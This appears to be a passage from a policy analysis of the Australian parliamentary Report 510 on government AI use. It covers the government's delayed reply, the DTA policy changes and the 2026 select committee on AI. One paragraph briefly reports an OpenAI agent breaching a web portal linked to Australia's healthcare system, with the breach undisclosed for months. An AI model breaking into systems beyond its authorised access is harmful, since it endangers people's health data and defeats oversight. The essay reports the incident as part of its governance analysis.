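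Approval would give Parliament influence. The DTA wrote its 2024 policy without needing a parliamentary vote, and a committee with a veto could have insisted on compulsory testing before the policy took effect. But members would share responsibility for whatever they approved. If an agency followed an approved guideline and harmed thousands of people, the committee that had approved the guideline would also investigate the failure, and it would have an incentive to blame the agency's execution rather than the guideline.

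The proposal would also cause delays, which is awkward given the report's strong concern about being outpaced. Every amendment to the DTA's guidance would wait for a committee of politicians with other duties, and an election could hold it up for months. The term "legislative rules" is also unclear. If it includes Acts, a handful of members could hold up a law that both Houses wanted.

Members of the governing party supported this. Riley's *Call for ‘continuous’ parliamentary oversight of AI in govt* described the committee as Labor-chaired, and Labor was in government, so a government MP was asking for a parliamentary veto over the government's own guidelines. A more modest version would let the new committee demand documents, question officials and publish its objections before a rule took effect, but ministers would still make the decision and take the blame for it.

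### Definitions, and separate guidance for each kind of AI

The fourth recommendation was that any guidance from the DTA or another agency should "clearly define all AI systems and applications", with separate guidance for each because the technologies differ so much. It had the least publicity of the four. Burney's foreword does not explain it, and the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's media release, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025), leaves it out.

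Two agencies with identical software could give an auditor different totals if they defined AI differently. The Tax Office used to define AI as systems that do things normally requiring human intelligence. In October 2024 it reported that it had adopted the OECD definition, which excludes the office's rules-based analytics.

The second recommendation already includes a common glossary, which would deal with that. Separate guidance for each technology is a weaker idea because the categories overlap. The New South Wales Government divides AI into generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision, and ChatGPT fits at least the first three. The DTA uses four slightly different categories. An official who wanted to use a chatbot to summarise complaints might have to consult several guides and work out which one took precedence.

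Risk also depends more on what an agency does with a tool than on how the tool works. Home Affairs uses computer vision to spot fraudulent documents, and an error could count against an honest applicant. The same kind of technology could sort photographs for a brochure. Guidance on computer vision would have to cover both uses, and would probably be too strict for sorting photographs or too lax for checking documents.

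The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the ADM+S researchers' complaint that the government already had too many standards, because it would add a new document for each technology. One set of minimum rules for every system, with extra guidance for particular uses such as recruitment or choosing whom to investigate, would have addressed that complaint and still allowed for the differences that concerned the committee.

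## What government and Parliament did next, March 2025 to December 2026

### The overdue reply

The government's reply to Report 510 was due in early September 2025, six months after the committee presented the report. Labor stayed in office after the May 2025 federal election, but Linda Burney retired and Josh Burns took over the committee. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Report 513* (2025), its annual report for 2024–25, lists 16 current members, only two of whom had belonged to the committee in the year it wrote Report 510. This left few members who had heard the evidence to press the government for a reply. Burns called the earlier committee's work a legacy to build on.

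On 15 December 2025 the inquiry page of the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit still listed no government response, though a reply could still have come in 2026. The first of the four recommendations is addressed to the Australian Public Service Commission and the fourth mainly to the DTA, and agencies normally reply by executive minute. In 2024–25 the committee received 49 executive minutes and six government responses, though it probably addresses most of its recommendations to agencies.

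Late replies are normal. Of the 97 replies due in 2024–25, including some left over from earlier years, 28 arrived on time and 27 arrived late. The response rate of 57 per cent was still the best in three years. These figures exclude the replies to Report 510 because they were due after June.

Other committees seem to fare worse. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, raised the problem with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in the House of Representatives on 4 February 2026 (Chaney, 2026, *Question to the Prime Minister*). She said that committees had produced 78 reports since Labor took office in 2022, and that the government had answered four within six months and had not answered 57 at all, which leaves 17 that it answered late. Albanese said that the government considered each report through cabinet, and that any spending had to go through a separate budget process first. He also said that the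 previous government's record suggested it had not bothered to respond at all.

This is a reasonable explanation for a slow reply on a new AI law or a statutory committee, which are decisions for cabinet. It is a poor explanation for a slow reply on the census recommendation, because the Commission writes the survey and could add a few questions at little cost.

The government did reply to a different AI inquiry, by the Senate's select committee on adopting AI. That committee finished its work in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later. At the same pace, a reply to Report 510 would have arrived in July 2026. The two inquiries overlap, and the response has a part on automated decision-making, but it answers the Senate committee's recommendations, so it isn't a reply to the JCPAA's.

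### Questions for public servants

The public list of variables from the 2025 census of public servants contains no question about AI, but the list omits some census items, so the Commission may still have asked about it. The census normally runs in May and June, which gave the Commission only about two months after Report 510 to write new questions, test them and consult the DTA, as the committee had asked. The 2026 census is a fairer test of whether the Commission took up the recommendation, because there was more than a year to prepare for it.

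A general question about whether staff use AI would meet only a small part of the committee's request. The committee also wanted to know how AI affected specific decisions and how staff checked its output. Answers to those questions would have given Parliament information that the Copilot trial had not.

### Binding rules without a law

The committee gave the government twelve months, until early March 2026, to convene a working group on binding rules for AI. During that time the government tightened its own rules, but through the executive. In November 2025 it published the APS AI Plan, a programme for spreading AI through the public service, and on 15 December version 2.0 of the DTA's policy took effect. The committee's page still showed no response on that date.

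Between them, the two documents made several things compulsory that the 2024 policy had left to each agency:

- AI training for staff
- a register of the agency's AI use cases
- an assessment of a use case's likely impact
- a Chief AI Officer in each agency

Agencies got extra time to meet several of the new duties, so the December date is only the start of the change.

The register and the impact assessment cover what the Tax Office audit found missing. A register should at least stop an agency from giving its auditors one list in September and a longer one in January. An impact assessment is less certain to help. The Tax Office already had a compulsory ethics framework and did not apply it to most of its models, so a second compulsory form would do little unless someone checks that officials complete it.

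Compulsory training is the change closest to what the committee asked for in Report 510, though the committee wanted it for all Commonwealth entities and the DTA's policy still does not bind them all. The DTA also had other reasons to act. Its evaluation of the Copilot trial had recommended better training months before the committee reported, and the ADM+S researchers had criticised the first policy for requiring so little. The committee may have added to the pressure, but the overlap alone doesn't show that it caused the change.

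The APS AI Plan also differs in aim from Report 510, which told the government to proceed with caution. The plan is meant to get public servants using AI more, and a Chief AI Officer's job is largely to make that happen. That makes the officer an awkward choice to tell colleagues that a particular system should not go ahead, especially in a small agency where the same person may also be responsible for compliance.

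The AI Review Committee, which dates from June 2026, could supply some of that restraint. It advises agencies on higher-risk uses of AI, but they don't have to follow its advice. This may still work reasonably well inside the public service, where ignoring written advice looks very bad once something goes wrong. It would work better if the public could read the advice too.

None of this fully does what the committee wanted from its working group. A policy cannot amend the Archives Act, so only Parliament can settle whether AI-generated material is a "record". An AI policy also doesn't cover automated systems that don't use AI, such as Robodebt. The Attorney-General's Department had opened its consultation on automated decision-making before the JCPAA's first hearing, so that reform began independently of Report 510. Delay to the reform matters because the employment department paused a legally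 required protection framework, citing the wider reform.

### Definitions, and what the public can learn

The DTA still uses one policy and one OECD definition for every kind of AI, with separate guidance for staff who use public generative AI tools. This partly meets the fourth recommendation but mostly predates it, because the DTA first issued interim guidance on those tools in 2023. The DTA has no comparable guidance distinguishing machine learning from computer vision, and agencies are probably better off without it, since the risk depends more on how AI is used than on the technique.

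The new registers are internal, so the public still has to rely on AI transparency statements, which agencies must review at least once a year. In its standard for these statements, the DTA asks agencies to classify their AI by how they use it (for example, workplace productivity or decision-making) and by area of work (such as service delivery or compliance and fraud detection). From these categories, a reader can learn that an agency uses AI to look for fraud, but not whether it has one model or 43, how often the models are wrong, or whether anyone has assessed them.

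Yearly updates let readers compare versions and notice, for example, that an agency has started using AI in decisions after previously saying it did not. But a change in wording can reflect a new system, a new definition or more careful drafting. When the Tax Office adopted the OECD definition, for instance, it changed what it counted as AI without shutting down any systems. A public version of the register, even with sensitive entries removed, would resolve most of these doubts.

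### The auditors' budget

An outside body has to test whether agencies follow the new rules, and the ANAO is the obvious candidate. It had described the Tax Office audit as the first in a series on AI. But on 25 March 2025, three weeks after Report 510, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit told Parliament that the ANAO's funding model was "simply not sustainable". The ANAO expected to lose about $6.1 million in 2024–25 and had asked for another $96.1 million over the budget period.

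The committee wanted 48 performance audits a year, but the ANAO said it could not afford that many, and Parliament received 44 in 2024–25. Audits of AI have to compete for those places with audits of defence contracts and aged care, and they need technical skills that the Auditor-General had said the office was still building. The committee was also worried that auditors increasingly had to use their legal powers to get information from agencies. Agencies that are slow to hand over contract files will probably be slow to hand over documentation for risk models too.

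### A temporary committee on AI

On 20 August 2026 both Houses resolved to create a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *From patchwork to playbook*, a note for the law firm Clayton Utz, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) expected the committee's recommendations to influence how AI is governed and used across the economy.

The Opposition took credit for the idea when Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the government's backing for "the Opposition's initiative". One of the three, Aaron Violi, had been a member of the JCPAA in the year it recommended a permanent AI committee, so he knew of the earlier proposal. This is only a weak link between the two committees, because by August 2026 there were many other reasons for a parliament to take an interest in AI.

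The new committee resembled the one in Report 510 in drawing on both Houses, and in little else.

| Feature | Committee recommended in Report 510 | Joint Select Committee of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | Resolution of both Houses |
| Lifespan | Permanent | About three months, to a final report in November |
| Main subject | AI and emerging technologies, with regular scrutiny of federal use | AI across the economy and society |
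| Federal rules and guidelines on AI | Its approval required | Could only recommend |
| Related statutory appointments | Its approval required | No say |
| Reporting | Every year | An early letter, then one final report |

Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired the committee, with the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as deputy. It had until 30 November to report on copyright, data centres, national security, jobs and much else. That gave it roughly half as long as the JCPAA, which had spent almost six months on government use of AI alone.

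### The October letter

The select committee sent early advice to Albanese on the night of 12 October, in a letter of more than six pages. A June 2026 incident dominated the security recommendations. An OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and nobody disclosed the breach until September. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

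The breach exposed a risk that Report 510 had barely discussed. The JCPAA had asked what might go wrong when an agency uses AI, but in this case the AI belonged to an overseas company and the target was a government system. Even a complete register of the government's own AI would not have listed it. The letter's request for an immediate review of the protections on government data was therefore a useful addition to the JCPAA's list, although it concerns security more than AI governance.

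The letter also caused an argument about the committee's independence. David Pocock, an independent senator, said that an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had vetted the recommendations before the committee sent them. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently.

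Pocock also complained that the chair had no time to consider changes. If so, the adviser's comments may not have altered much. It still looks bad for the office that receives a committee's advice to comment on it first. Creating the committee by Act, as Report 510 proposed, would not have solved this, because an Act can make a committee permanent but can't make its government members less loyal to their party. Such influence might matter more for a committee with a veto, because the members' approval of the government's rules is not much of a check if the Prime Minister's office can steer them.

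Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW, complained in *The Guardian* that members had gone too easy on Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared as a witness on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions. Duniam's irritation is understandable, but it supports the case for a permanent committee. Members who work on a subject for years, with specialist staff, should need less help deciding what to ask. The campaign group GetUp objected that Labor and the Coalition dominated the inquiry.

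### The permanent committee comes back

The final report appeared by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. One revives the JCPAA's idea of a dedicated parliamentary committee on AI, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported. The October letter had already described the committee's job as monitoring AI and rapidly reviewing new regulation when required.

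The power to review a rule is much weaker than the power to approve it, and probably wiser, though ministers could ignore the members' views. Even so, two parliamentary committees with very different remits have now concluded, 20 months apart, that occasional inquiries are not enough. Members of both major parties supported the second committee's conclusion, which improves its chances of being adopted.

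Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes the senator as saying that the major parties were "not taking the risks of AI seriously". The article's account of the dissent is mostly about data centres and copyright, a fair indication of how far the political argument had moved from departments' use of AI.

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory AI safety and security protections and raised the idea of an AI Safety Regulator, which the select committee then supported. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review recommends that officials consider rules for reporting incidents, but creates no new duty and sets no start date.

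These measures appear to be aimed mainly at powerful models and the companies that build them. A safety regulator could test whether a frontier model is likely to break into a hospital system, yet never examine a tax model that sends nudges to the wrong people. Unless its remit covers government agencies as users of AI, it would not advance the JCPAA's request for enforceable public-sector rules. The select committee's recommendations are not law either. Under the same six-month expectation, the government should respond to them by about the end of May 2027.
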